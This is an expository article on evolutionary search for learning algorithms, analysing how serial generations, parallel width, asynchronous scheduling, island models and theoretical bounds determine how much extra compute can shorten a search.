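# Serial generations and parallel compute in evolutionary search for learning algorithms

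## How evolution searches for learning algorithms, and where the time goes

Evolutionary search is a method of optimisation modelled on natural selection. A computer tests many possible solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones and tests altered copies of them. Machine learning researchers use it to look for better learning algorithms, where a single test can be a whole training run that lasts hours or days. Extra machines can run more tests at once, but each round of tests depends on the results of the previous one, so a search can still take a long time even with plenty of computing power.

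### What the search looks for

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data into a function. Give it several thousand emails with labels, and it returns a spam filter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, define it as a map from a training set to a function f, where the aim is to make the expected loss of f (a measure of its errors) as small as possible. Most learning algorithms also have hyperparameters: settings such as the learning rate or the number of units in a network, which somebody has to fix before training starts. If λ stands for those settings, each choice of λ gives a slightly different algorithm, A_λ, with its own quality:

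Ψ(λ) = average loss, on held-out validation data, of the function that A_λ returns

Ψ generally has no known formula. Finding its value at one λ requires training a model with those settings and measuring the result. Training is itself an optimisation, usually iterative, so the search for good settings is an outer loop around an inner loop.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used the outer loop to search over entire algorithms, not just settings. The algorithms were small programs built from 65 basic mathematical operations. Each program has three parts: Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn adjusts the memory using the correct answer. To score a program, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on validation examples and averages the loss. Starting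 from empty programs, the search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent.

In much of this work, edits by language models have since replaced random ones. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to rewrite the update rules of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The rest of the procedure was similar to that of evolutionary algorithms from decades earlier.

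### The loop

Stripped of its variants, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
population = some initial candidates, each with a score
repeat until time runs out:
    parents    = pick from the better-scoring candidates
    children   = W altered copies of the parents
    scores     = evaluate all W children in parallel
    population = keep the best, drop the rest
```

A candidate is one learning algorithm, program or hyperparameter setting that the search tests. A fitness evaluation is the test that scores a candidate. A generation is one pass through the search loop, which scores a batch of candidates and uses the results to produce the next batch.

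Searches differ in how they select and vary candidates. In each cycle, *AutoML-Zero* draws a random sample of programs from the population (typically ten out of 100 to 1,000), copies the best one, mutates the copy, and discards the oldest program in the population. Sygkounas and colleagues accept a new candidate only if it scores at least as well as its population's average, and it then replaces the worst member. They produce about two thirds of their candidates by rewriting one component of a single parent and the rest by combining two parents.

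Nearly all the time goes into evaluation. In *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully*, a guide based on three decades of industrial projects, Jakob (2021) reports that in almost every application, evaluating candidates takes much longer than making them, and that a search may need tens of thousands of evaluations or more. The usual remedy is to spread the evaluations over many machines.

A worker is a processor, or group of processors, that evaluates one candidate at a time. Evaluation time is the wall-clock time from the start of an evaluation to its score. Parallel width is the number of candidates the workers evaluate at once. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of evaluations in which each one depends on the result of the one before.

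*Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (Lehre and Sudholt, 2019) presents a mathematical model of parallel search that distinguishes the total number of evaluations from the depth, which is the number of successive rounds. In each round, the algorithm chooses λ candidates to evaluate. It can use all results from earlier rounds but none from the current round. A round of a thousand candidates therefore adds a thousand evaluations to the total but only one to the depth. Lehre and Sudholt also point out that a larger batch can reduce the number of generations while increasing the number of evaluations, because some candidates would have been different or unnecessary if the results of others in the batch had been available.

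### Compute, evaluations and elapsed time

Total compute (processor-hours), the number of evaluations, and elapsed time can vary independently, but discussions of how much search a project can do often conflate them.

A search's total compute depends on the number of evaluations and the compute used for each, which can vary. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved variants of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They estimate that fully evaluating 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours per search. Evaluating the same number in stages took about 87, or about 15 times less. Most candidates received only 50,000 training steps with one random seed, a smaller pool went on to 200,000 steps with two seeds, and five finalists got the full million steps with three.

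A search's elapsed time can also change while its total compute stays nearly the same. In the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, each candidate trains on five tasks with five random seeds per task, for a total of 25 training runs. Every generation adds 24 new candidates to each of the search's separate sub-populations, which requires at least 600 training runs. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, ten generations take about twelve and a half days and 1,200 GPU-hours. The runs within a generation don't depend on each other, so with enough GPUs a generation would take only about as long as its slowest run, and total compute would hardly change. The ten generations would still have to run one after another.

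For a synchronous search, one that waits for a whole generation before it starts the next, the accounting is short. With one worker for each candidate:

evaluations = generations × width

elapsed time = generations × (evaluation time + overhead)

The second line leaves out width, which is correct only when there is at least one worker for each candidate. If 100 workers share a generation of 1,000 candidates, each has to evaluate ten in turn, so the evaluation part of the generation takes ten times as long, and adding workers shortens it. Once each candidate has its own worker, extra workers only allow a larger generation.

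Overhead is the time it takes to produce the new candidates, send them out and collect the scores. It can change as the number of workers rises. *GPU Based Differential Evolution* (2024) warns that the process that hands out the work can become a bottleneck, and Cantú-Paz and Goldberg's *On the Scalability of Parallel Genetic Algorithms* aims to find the number of processors that minimises execution time for several types of parallel search. When evaluation times vary between candidates, the search has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next generation. *GPU Based Differential Evolution* describes an asynchronous alternative, which continues with whatever results are available.

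### Thirty days, three ways

Suppose a laboratory has 30 days and 1,000 workers, each evaluation takes one day, and overhead is negligible. It can run 30 generations of 1,000 candidates. With a million workers, it could run 30 generations of a million candidates. With the original 1,000 workers but 15-minute evaluations, it could run 96 generations of 1,000 candidates a day, or 2,880 generations in total.

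| Workers | Evaluation time | Generations in 30 days | Evaluations | Compute (worker-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 30 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | 30 | 30,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 15 minutes | 2,880 | 2,880,000 | 30,000 |

Using a million workers gives by far the most evaluations, but it takes a thousand times the compute and adds no depth. Shortening the evaluation gives 96 times the depth with no extra compute. Its value depends on whether a 15-minute test selects the same candidates as a one-day test would, because otherwise the search will spend its 2,880 steps optimizing for the wrong thing.

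Overhead also matters more when evaluations are short. Five minutes per generation would add only two and a half hours to the 30 one-day generations, but it would cut the number of 15-minute generations from 2,880 to 2,160.

The owner of a million processors could also group them into 1,000 workers of 1,000 processors each. If each group trained a model 96 times as fast as a single processor does, which is under a tenth of the ideal speedup, the laboratory could run its 2,880 generations of 1,000 without reducing the amount of training in the one-day test. The number of generations in the second row is therefore fixed at 30 only if more hardware cannot speed up an individual training run.

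### Depth one and width one

Random search is at one extreme. It picks every candidate without regard to any result, so its serial depth is one. Bergstra and Bengio note that the trials are independent, so a researcher can run them all at once, add more later, or ignore the ones that crashed. In the theoretical best case, running K trials in parallel lets the search reach a given performance K times sooner, according to *Asynchronous Random Search*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

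For some problems, a search of depth one is good enough. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search over 32 hyperparameters of deep belief networks (an early type of deep neural network) with manual tuning by experts, which was partly sequential. Random search did statistically as well on four of seven data sets and better on one. They argue that this is because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any given data set, so random guesses cover the important ones quite well.

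In searches over whole programs, however, Real and colleagues found that acceptable algorithms for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10^12, and random search could not make enough progress. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, treats random sampling as the limiting case of parallel search. It reports that, for most problems, the number of evaluations needed differs by large factors between methods that use earlier results and methods that ignore them.

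The opposite extreme is a single chain of edits, with a width of one. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes one such case, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a coding agent to improve the training code of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together they made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. A chain of that length was practical only because the experiments were so short. At one day each, 700 experiments would take almost two years.

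The 700 experiments also may not all have needed to run in sequence. The agent ran an average of 35 experiments for every change it kept, and a team of agents might have tried many of the failures at the same time. Karpathy named parallel, collaborating agents as the next step.

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) describe choosing between parallel and sequential search as trading concurrent computing resources against time. They judge that sequential methods generally give the best solutions, but that long training runs often make them impractical. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) says of testing settings one by one that "we simply cannot wait years". Evolutionary search lies between the two extremes, and whoever sets it up has to decide how many candidates to test in each generation and how many generations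 to run.

### One chain inside another

The time inside an evaluation has a serial structure of its own. Jaderberg and colleagues write training as a repeated update, θ ← step(θ | h), where θ stands for the model's parameters and h for the hyperparameters. Written out in full, a run of T steps is step(… step(step(θ | h₁) | h₂) … | h_T). Each step needs the parameters that the previous step produced, and the whole sequence can take days, weeks or months. Serial depth, as defined above, counts evaluations, so it leaves this inner chain out. The clock does not: if a search runs for 30 generations and each evaluation takes 100,000 training steps, three million steps lie end to end between the start and the final score. (Population-based training avoids much of this by letting new trials continue from models that are already partly trained.)

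Some theory addresses whether parallel hardware can shorten the inner chain. In *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) study how many successive rounds of queries an algorithm needs to find a point where a function's slope is at most ε. Each round may contain a very large number of queries (any polynomial in the number of variables). For smooth functions in sufficiently many dimensions, the worst case takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Ordinary gradient descent already achieves that with one query per round, so the extra queries do not improve the rate. The proof uses functions that hide a sequence of clues, and each batch of queries almost certainly reveals only the next one. In a small, fixed number of dimensions, however, a fine enough grid of queries finds such a point in a single round.

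This is a worst-case result, and a real network's loss surface may be easier to optimize than a function built to be difficult. The result also bounds only the number of steps, and faster or more numerous chips can still shorten each step. Even so, it is a reason to expect that some of the inner chain will remain however much hardware is added.

In an evolutionary search for learning algorithms, the steps inside each training run happen one after another, and each generation must finish before the next can begin. How much of the resulting delay can more machines remove, and does the rest limit how fast AI systems could improve the methods that produce their successors?

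## Keeping workers busy without waiting for a whole generation

The arithmetic so far assumes that every evaluation takes the same time, which is rarely true for learning algorithms. A simple neural network may train in a few minutes while a larger one needs several days (Liang, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2023, *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures*). When the candidates are programs, one can take far longer to run than another (Rivers, Bertels and Tauritz, 2015, *Asynchronous Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*). In some tasks, the time also depends on the score. A simulated car with a good controller drives longer before it crashes, so good controllers take longer to test (Scott, Coletti and colleagues, *Avoiding Excess Computation in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*). Slow network connections, mixed hardware and job scheduling add further variation, according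 to the same paper.

### What waiting costs

Suppose each of 1,000 workers evaluates one candidate, and the evaluation times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. About two thirds finish within the hour, and a few take much longer. The distribution is memoryless, so an evaluation that has already run for three hours still has an average of one hour left. With 1,000 evaluations running, the first finishes after an average of 1/1,000 of an hour. The next, with 999 still running, takes another 1/999 of an hour on average, and so on down to the last, which runs alone for an average of one hour.

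expected time for the batch = 1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 7.5 hours

This sum is the 1,000th harmonic number. Each worker works for one hour on average in those 7.5 hours, so the workers are busy about 13% of the time. Harmonic numbers grow roughly with the logarithm of the batch size, so larger generations take longer and leave workers idle for more of the time. A batch of a million on a million workers would take about 14.4 hours and keep them busy only 7% of the time. Real training times may have a shorter tail than this. A time limit would cut the tail off, but it would also discard every slow candidate.

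### One result at a time

Steady-state asynchronous evolution drops the generation altogether. In the version that Scott and colleagues use, a controller program works as follows:

1. It creates random candidates and sends them out to the workers.
2. As the scores come in, it puts the scored candidates into a population until the population reaches a fixed size.
3. After that, whenever a worker returns a score, the controller compares the new candidate with a randomly chosen member of the population, and the new one takes that member's place if it is better.
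4. The controller then picks a parent from the population as it stands at that moment, makes an altered copy and sends it to the free worker.

No worker waits for any other. With the exponentially distributed evaluation times above, 1,000 workers would complete about 1,000 evaluations an hour, compared with about 134 in the synchronous search.

Serial depth is harder to count here because there are no generations, so counting it means following the lineage. A random starting candidate has depth one, a child is one deeper than its deepest parent, and the depth of the search is the largest depth any candidate reaches. The time a lineage takes is the sum of its evaluation times, plus any time each parent spent in the population before it reproduced.

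In 30 days, the synchronous search completes about 96 generations of 7.5 hours each. An asynchronous lineage whose evaluations take an hour on average could reach a depth of about 720 if every parent reproduced as soon as it had a score. But if every evaluation took exactly one hour, the synchronous search would also complete 720 generations, and no asynchronous lineage could be longer. Asynchrony removes the idle time between evaluations that depend on each other, but it doesn't shorten the evaluations themselves. Consistent with this, Depolli (2010) found in *Parallelization of an Evolutionary Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization* that a much simpler synchronous algorithm performed as well as his asynchronous one on identical processors with constant evaluation times.

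Liang and colleagues tested a compromise between the two schemes. Their method keeps K candidates in a queue or under evaluation, and makes M new ones as soon as any M evaluations finish. In their largest test, which evolved networks that write captions for images, K was 300 and M was 100, with up to 200 rented GPU machines. The asynchronous search took 130,000 seconds to reach the quality that the synchronous one reached in 300,000, a speedup of 2.3. Each method was run only once. Both had about the same fitness after a given number of generations, but the asynchronous generations took less time.

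Generations in the asynchronous and synchronous runs don't measure depth in the same way, however. The asynchronous search has 300 candidates in the system and gets 100 back per generation, so a candidate returns on average three generations after the search submits it. Over 50 generations, a typical lineage is therefore around 17 evaluations long, though lineages of quickly evaluated candidates could be longer. The synchronous run completed 14 generations.

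Idle time doesn't fully explain some of the speedups in the paper. On a logic problem with 4,000 workers and artificial delays modelled on a real architecture search, the method was 14 times as fast as the synchronous version. Even with exponentially distributed evaluation times, eliminating idle time would give a speedup of only about nine for a batch of 4,000. On a sorting problem the speedup was 2.2, but 32 processors shared 1,000 candidates, so a synchronous search would have had little idle time. Most of that gain probably came from using new results after every ten evaluations instead of every thousand.

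### Out-of-date results

The first cost of asynchrony is that the search makes each new candidate without the results of the evaluations still in progress. By the time the candidate has its own score, the population may look quite different. Depolli calls this selection lag, and measures it as the number of times the population could have changed while a candidate was under evaluation. With W equally fast workers, about W − 1 other results arrive in that time. If W is 1,000 and the population has 100 members, the search could in principle replace the whole population several times over before a child reports back. (A language model that writes candidates from a prompt listing earlier results can fall behind in the same way.)

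Depolli tested the effect on two practical problems, controlling a steel-casting process and fitting a heart simulator to measured electrocardiograms. With few processors relative to the population, the asynchronous search made about as much progress per evaluation as the original algorithm, but it made noticeably less once the number of processors approached the population size. When he simulated 10 to 20 times as many processors as population members, progress per evaluation was worse still, but the search found good solutions sooner than with fewer processors because it completed so many more evaluations.

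In *Effect of Global Parallelism*, however, Rasheed and Davison (1999) found no significant disturbance in several engineering design problems, even with about as many processors as population members. The damage evidently depends on the problem and the algorithm, and none of these experiments involved searching for learning algorithms.

*Performance Comparison of Generational and Steady-State Asynchronous Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Zăvoianu, Lughofer and colleagues, gives a way to judge whether asynchrony is worthwhile. An asynchronous search may need more evaluations to match the quality that a synchronous search reaches in a fixed time, but it also completes more evaluations in that time. It wins if it completes more than it needs. On two problems in the design of electric motors and drives, it saved about 25% and 12% of the total time. These savings are useful, but much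 smaller than the sevenfold difference in throughput in the exponential example.

### Quick candidates get more offspring

The second drawback is evaluation-time bias. While a slow candidate is being evaluated, a quick one can be scored, reproduce, and have grandchildren. Its descendants may fill the population before the slow candidate can compete.

Scott and De Jong demonstrated the effect in 2015, and Karns and Desell (2025) rebuilt the experiment from scratch in *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*. They simulated a search with ten workers and a population of ten on a function with two basins, A and B, each with its own minimum. They varied how long candidates in each basin took to evaluate and ran a million simulations per setting. When the basins were equally deep and their candidates took equally long to evaluate, half of the runs ended in A. That share rose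 to 74% when candidates in A were faster to evaluate and fell to 26% when they were slower.

The bias matters more when one basin is better. Karns and Desell made B one and a half times as deep as A, so a run that ended in A had found the worse solution. They also compared three remedies. The simplest is to evaluate the initial population synchronously, so that the search doesn't start with only candidates that are quick to evaluate. Another, introduced by Scott and colleagues, lets candidates become parents while still under evaluation. The third, which Harada (2021) proposed in *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias*, counts how often each lineage has reproduced and picks the parents with the lowest counts.

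| Share of runs ending in the worse basin | Worse basin slower | Equal times | Worse basin faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18% | 39% | 64% |
| Synchronous first population | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Parents still under evaluation | 34% | 40% | 45% |
| Parents with the lowest counts | 34% | 39% | 45% |

All three remedies bring the outcome closer to what it would be if every evaluation took the same time. This helps when the worse solutions are quick to evaluate, but hurts when they are slow, because in that case the bias was favoring the better solutions.

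Scott and colleagues tested their remedy in a harsher case, with one good candidate among 49 poor ones that were 100 times as fast to evaluate. In runs that used only copying and selection, the remedy reduced the median time for the good type to take over the population from 621.5 to 505.5 units. On a real task, training a controller for a simulated racing car, ten runs with the remedy did not differ significantly from ten without it.

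The bias also depends on the algorithm. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) found that, in most cases, evaluation times had little effect on the results of one algorithm, GOMEA. Its candidates do not all compete with each other for places in the population, so those that are quick to evaluate can't take it over.

For learning algorithms, Liang and colleagues see the bias as tolerable or even useful, since people often want networks that train quickly. But they acknowledge that the networks that take longest to evaluate may perform best. If the goal is an algorithm that makes good use of a very long training run, a search that favours quick candidates could steadily lose the algorithms that do this.

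### Separate populations

Another way to reduce waiting is to divide the population. In an island model, each group of workers evolves its own subpopulation, or island, and islands occasionally send copies of good candidates to their neighbours, which is called migration. *AutoML-Zero* also used migration. When migration is infrequent, islands wait for each other less often, and delays partly average out in between. Suppose 1,000 islands have one worker each, evaluation times are exponential as before, and the islands synchronize after every ten evaluations. The slowest island would take about 24 hours to do work that takes ten hours on average, so the workers would be busy about 42% of the time instead of 13%. Islands can also run asynchronously and not wait at all.

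The main reason to use islands, though, is to preserve diversity. In a single population, the descendants of an early leader can quickly crowd out all other candidates, including some that might have turned out better after a few more changes. *Enhancing Cluster Geometry Optimization* (2014), which applies islands to a problem in chemistry, explains that borders between islands keep a temporary leader from dominating but may also prevent useful combinations of candidates from different islands.

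How fast good candidates spread depends on which islands are neighbours. *General Upper Bounds on the Runtime of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2014) proves speedups for several arrangements. In a ring of 100 islands where each sends candidates to both of its neighbours, a good candidate needs 50 migrations to reach the far side. If every island is connected to every other, the candidate needs only one migration, but each round then uses 9,900 connections instead of 200, and the islands soon resemble a single population.

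Islands also seem to change how much evaluation-time bias matters. In *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction*, Singh, Lyu and Desell (2026) ran an asynchronous search for forecasting networks on ten islands of ten candidates. Neither early parenthood nor Harada's counts significantly reduced the error when used alone. Emptying the worst island after every 50 evaluations and refilling it with altered copies of the best candidate from the best island did help. On data from a coal power plant, this cut the average error by 23%, and the average network grew from 59 connections to 143.

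Singh and colleagues infer that the refills stop the bias from building up. The larger networks fit that explanation, but refilling an island from the current leader also concentrates the search on the best candidate found so far, which could lower the error by itself. The result also doesn't show that the search became faster, because each run was limited to 10,000 evaluations but not in hours, and larger networks usually take longer to train.

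### Asynchronous successive halving

Hyperparameter search has a similar waiting problem, and *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* solves it in a similar way with asynchronous successive halving (ASHA). Ordinary successive halving trains many settings briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. Its stages are called rungs. If it keeps a third each time, the rungs might come after one, three and nine hours of training. At every rung, the search must wait for the slowest setting to finish before it can choose which ones to keep.

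ASHA assigns each worker's next job using the scores already available. When a worker becomes free, ASHA looks for a setting that is in the top third of its rung's results so far and has not yet been promoted, starting with the highest rung that allows promotion. If it finds one, the worker trains that setting to the next rung. Otherwise, the worker starts a new random setting on the bottom rung.

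The drawback is again that some decisions rest on incomplete results. Once three settings have finished the first rung, the best of them moves up, even if it would have ranked 200th out of 300. Such mistakes become rarer as more scores come in. They also do less harm than evaluation-time bias does in an evolutionary search, because a setting that moves up early has no offspring and only uses some training time that a better setting could have had.

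For the same reason, ASHA does not build up improvements over successive candidates. It draws new settings at random, so every lineage has a depth of one. More workers let it try more settings, but a setting that reaches the top rung still needs nine hours of training, or 13 if training restarts from scratch at each rung.

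## How far more candidates can replace more generations in theory

Even when good scheduling keeps every worker busy, a thousand extra candidates in one generation usually help less than a thousand spread over later generations, because the later ones can build on earlier results. In theory, more candidates per generation can replace more generations well when improvements are rare, but poorly when improvements are plentiful and the search has to add them up one after another.

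### The best of N draws

Suppose a search draws candidates at random, scores them all at once and keeps the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 candidates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

The chance that a normal draw lies more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N draws tends to lie near the height that one draw in N reaches, and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives

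x ≈ √(2 ln N)

The formula somewhat overestimates the best score at these sizes (it gives 3.72 for 1,000 candidates and 5.26 for a million), but it shows how slowly that score rises. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million takes 1,000 times as many evaluations and adds 1.62 standard deviations. A second generation of 1,000 would add 3.24 if its candidates varied as widely around the first winner as the first batch did around its mean.

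These figures assume the draws are independent. Candidates that share a parent or come from the same language model often resemble each other. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected lead over the mean shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the lead, so the best of a million candidates has an expected lead of 2.43 standard deviations, slightly less than the best of 100 independent candidates.

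These estimates also assume exact scores. Training the same algorithm with another random seed gives a different result, so the top score in a large batch is partly luck. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has a true quality only 2.29 standard deviations above the mean on average. Repeat tests can then be a better use of workers than more candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates four times each gives a winner about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with about 2.6 for testing 4,000 candidates once each. The repeats can run in parallel, so they add nothing to serial depth.

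The shape of the distribution matters even more. The table below gives the winner's expected lead over the mean, in standard deviations, for four distributions. In the first, scores are spread evenly up to a maximum, as accuracies near 100% might be. In the last, the chance of a score above x falls as 1/x³.

| Candidates | Hard ceiling | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
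| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 13.4 | 155 |

With normal scores, one generation of a million candidates gains as much as one and a half generations of a thousand. With the power law, it gains as much as eleven. So extra candidates can replace many generations if a few candidates are enormously better than the rest, but they replace none when scores are near a ceiling. It is hard to know in advance which situation applies, because a sample of a few hundred candidates is unlikely to include a one-in-a-million candidate.

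### Rare improvements

Drawing candidates from a fixed distribution leaves out inheritance. Theorists study inheritance with simple algorithms such as the (1+λ) algorithm, which keeps a single candidate, a string of n bits. In each generation it makes λ copies, where λ is the parallel width, and flips each bit of each copy with probability 1/n. The best copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

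Two standard test problems are OneMax, which counts the ones in the string, and LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero. The string 1110110 scores five on OneMax and three on LeadingOnes. The best string is all ones in both cases. On OneMax the search can correct the zeros in any order, but on LeadingOnes it has to work from left to right.

On LeadingOnes with n = 1,000, a copy improves on its parent only if it flips the first zero and keeps all the ones before it. The chance of this is about 1 in 1,000 when that zero is at the start of the string and 1 in 2,700 when it is near the end. A search that makes one copy per generation therefore spends nearly all its time on failures, which could be tested in parallel instead. With 1,000 copies per generation, between 31% and 63% of generations contain an improvement. With a million copies, almost every generation does, but hundreds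 of the improved copies have corrected the same bit. In about half of the generations, a copy also corrects the next zero. The search is only about three times as fast as it was with 1,000 copies.

Lehre and Sudholt prove that the useful width on LeadingOnes is of order n, a limit they call the cut-off. Below the cut-off the speedup is linear, so k times as many workers cut the number of generations by a factor of about k. Above it, the total number of evaluations grows faster than the number of generations falls.

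A general version of this reasoning underlies the speedups that Lässig and Sudholt proved for islands. Suppose a search has to climb through m levels of quality, and one worker has a chance s_i of leaving level i in each generation. On average it needs at most the sum of all the waiting times, Σ 1/s_i. With μ islands that all send each other their best candidates, the number of generations is at most of the order of

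m + (1/μ) × Σ 1/s_i

Adding islands shrinks the second term because the waiting is divided among them. The first term depends only on the number of levels, so adding islands doesn't change it.

A search can use more parallel candidates when each step is harder. In the Jump problem on n bits, the search has to flip k particular bits at once to cross a gap just before the optimum. A single island needs on the order of n^k generations. According to Lässig and Sudholt, n^(k−1) fully connected islands reduce this to the order of n. If n = 100 and k = 3, using 10,000 islands reduces the number of generations from the order of a million to the order of a hundred.

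In practice nobody knows the odds of an improvement beforehand. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2011) analyses a scheme that doubles the number of candidates per generation after every generation without an improvement, and returns to one candidate after a success. If an improvement has odds of one in a million, a search with one candidate per generation takes a million evaluations on average to find it. With doubling, the search takes on average between 17 and 22 generations and at most two million evaluations, but it needs a supply of workers that can grow to around a million by the end.

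Karpathy's coding agent kept 20 of the 700 changes it tried, or one in 35. If those odds stayed the same, a batch of 35 changes tested in parallel on the current best version would contain an improvement 64% of the time. Finding 20 improvements would then take about 31 successive batches, or about 1,100 experiments, instead of 700 experiments run one after another. Even much larger batches would still have to be run 20 times, unless the agent could find bigger improvements or adopt several at once.

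### A floor for searches that only mutate

Parallel candidates help less on OneMax. About half the bits in a random string are zeros, and flipping any one of them improves the string, so a search that tries one candidate per generation often finds an improvement until few zeros remain.

Lehre and Sudholt prove a lower limit for all searches that make each new candidate from a single earlier one and treat all bit positions, and both bit values, alike. Evolutionary algorithms that use only standard mutation fit this description, and so does simulated annealing. To find a given target string, such a search needs a number of evaluations at least of the order of

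λn / ln λ + n ln n

Dividing by λ gives the floor on the number of generations:

n / ln λ + (n ln n) / λ

The limit holds with overwhelming probability for any function on bit strings. The target can also be a very large set of strings, such as all the local optima of a hard scheduling or packing problem.

The first term comes from a calculation like the one for the best of N draws. Once most bits are right, a random flip is much more likely to spoil a correct bit than to repair a wrong one. The chance that a child beats the closest string so far by z bits therefore falls exponentially with z, at least as fast as 2^(−z/2). Among λ children, the largest gain is unlikely to be much more than 2 log₂ λ bits, which is about 20 bits for a thousand children and 40 for a million. If a search starts a fixed fraction of n away from its target and gains at most on the order of ln λ bits per generation,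 it needs on the order of n / ln λ generations. The other term arises because random flips have to hit every wrong bit at least once and the last few take a long time to hit, which is unrelated to parallelism.

When the width λ is small, the second term of the floor is larger, and doubling λ halves it. Once λ is large enough for the first term to be larger, halving that term requires squaring λ. On OneMax, this change happens when λ is of order ln n × ln ln n, which is about 13 for n = 1,000, up to a constant factor. The change happens at a far larger λ on LeadingOnes, because a serial search wastes far more evaluations on it.

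The proof's constant for the first term, 1/60, is too small to give useful figures. With n = 1,000 and a million candidates per generation, it shows only that the search needs at least 1,000 / (60 × 13.8), or about 1.2, generations. Lehre and Sudholt describe a version of the (1+λ) algorithm that flips more bits while it is far from the optimum. They prove that it averages at most about 414 generations on OneMax for the same n and λ. The minimum for OneMax therefore lies between about 1.2 and 414 generations, so the theorem supports the shape of the curve but not a particular number of generations.

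Measurements fill some of this gap. Rodionova, Antonov and colleagues (2019), in *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates*, ran several versions of the (1+λ) algorithm on OneMax, 100 times for each setting. With 10,000 bits and a fixed mutation rate, they obtained these averages:

| Candidates per generation | Generations | Speedup | Total evaluations |
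|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147,008 | 1 | 147,008 |
| 10 | 16,373 | 9 | 163,730 |
| 100 | 3,790 | 39 | 379,000 |
| 400 | 2,486 | 59 | 994,400 |
| 3,200 | 1,776 | 83 | 5,683,200 |

Ten candidates per generation give nine tenths of a linear speedup. Increasing the number of candidates 32-fold, from 100 to 3,200, only about halves the number of generations needed. With 3,200 candidates per generation, a version that adjusts its own mutation rate needed 1,227 generations. The best version with one candidate per generation needed 90,459, so using 3,200 times as many candidates gave a 74-fold speedup. The proven lower bound for 3,200 candidates is about 29 generations, far fewer than any of these algorithms needed.

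Under a logarithmic law, adding workers would help the laboratory that had 30 days and one-day evaluations only a little. Since ln 1,000,000 is twice ln 1,000, a generation of a million candidates would produce about twice as much progress as a generation of a thousand. The laboratory would get about as far in 30 generations with a million workers as in 60 with a thousand. With 15-minute evaluations, it could run 2,880 generations in the same 30 days.

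### Where the logarithm comes from

Logarithms appear in so many of these results because the number of possible sequences of outcomes in a search grows exponentially with the number of steps. A search of width one that either accepts or rejects each candidate can use spare workers to score the current candidate along with the two it might try next, one for each outcome. Covering every possible outcome for j steps takes 2^j − 1 evaluations in a single round, so about a thousand workers can cover ten steps and about a million can cover twenty. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) note in *Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms Performing Pairwise Comparisons* that this technique, called speculative parallelization, guarantees that speed grows logarithmically with the number of workers.

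An ordinary batch of children from one parent covers only the branch of this tree where every candidate fails. When failures are common, the search usually follows that branch, so the speedup is close to linear.

Teytaud and Fournier (2008), in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, use the same kind of counting to set a limit. They look at searches that learn only how candidates rank, and not their actual scores. Let K be the number of different results a generation can have, which they call the branching factor. After g generations the search has followed one of at most K^g paths, so it can give at most K^g different answers. If the optimum could be in any of M distinguishable places, then K^g must be about as large as M for the search to be reliable:

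g ≥ log M / log K (approximately)

If a search records only which of its λ candidates won, each generation has λ possible results and so provides at most log₂ λ bits of information. That is about 10 bits for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. This limit holds for any problem and any way of generating candidates.

Searches that use more of the ranking can learn more. Cauwet and colleagues derive a limit for differential evolution, which compares each member of the population with one altered version. A generation makes λ comparisons, each with two possible results, so it yields at most λ bits. If the function is a round bowl, whose value depends only on the distance to the optimum, each comparison shows which side of a plane the optimum is on. In a space of D dimensions, λ planes create at most (λ + 1)^D regions, so a generation yields at most the smaller of λ and D log₂(λ + 1) bits.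 With 100 dimensions, the limit is 100 bits for 100 candidates, 997 for 1,000 and 1,993 for a million.

For continuous problems, the usual result is a speedup that can be close to linear up to a population about the size of the problem's dimension, perhaps a few times larger, and is at most logarithmic beyond that.

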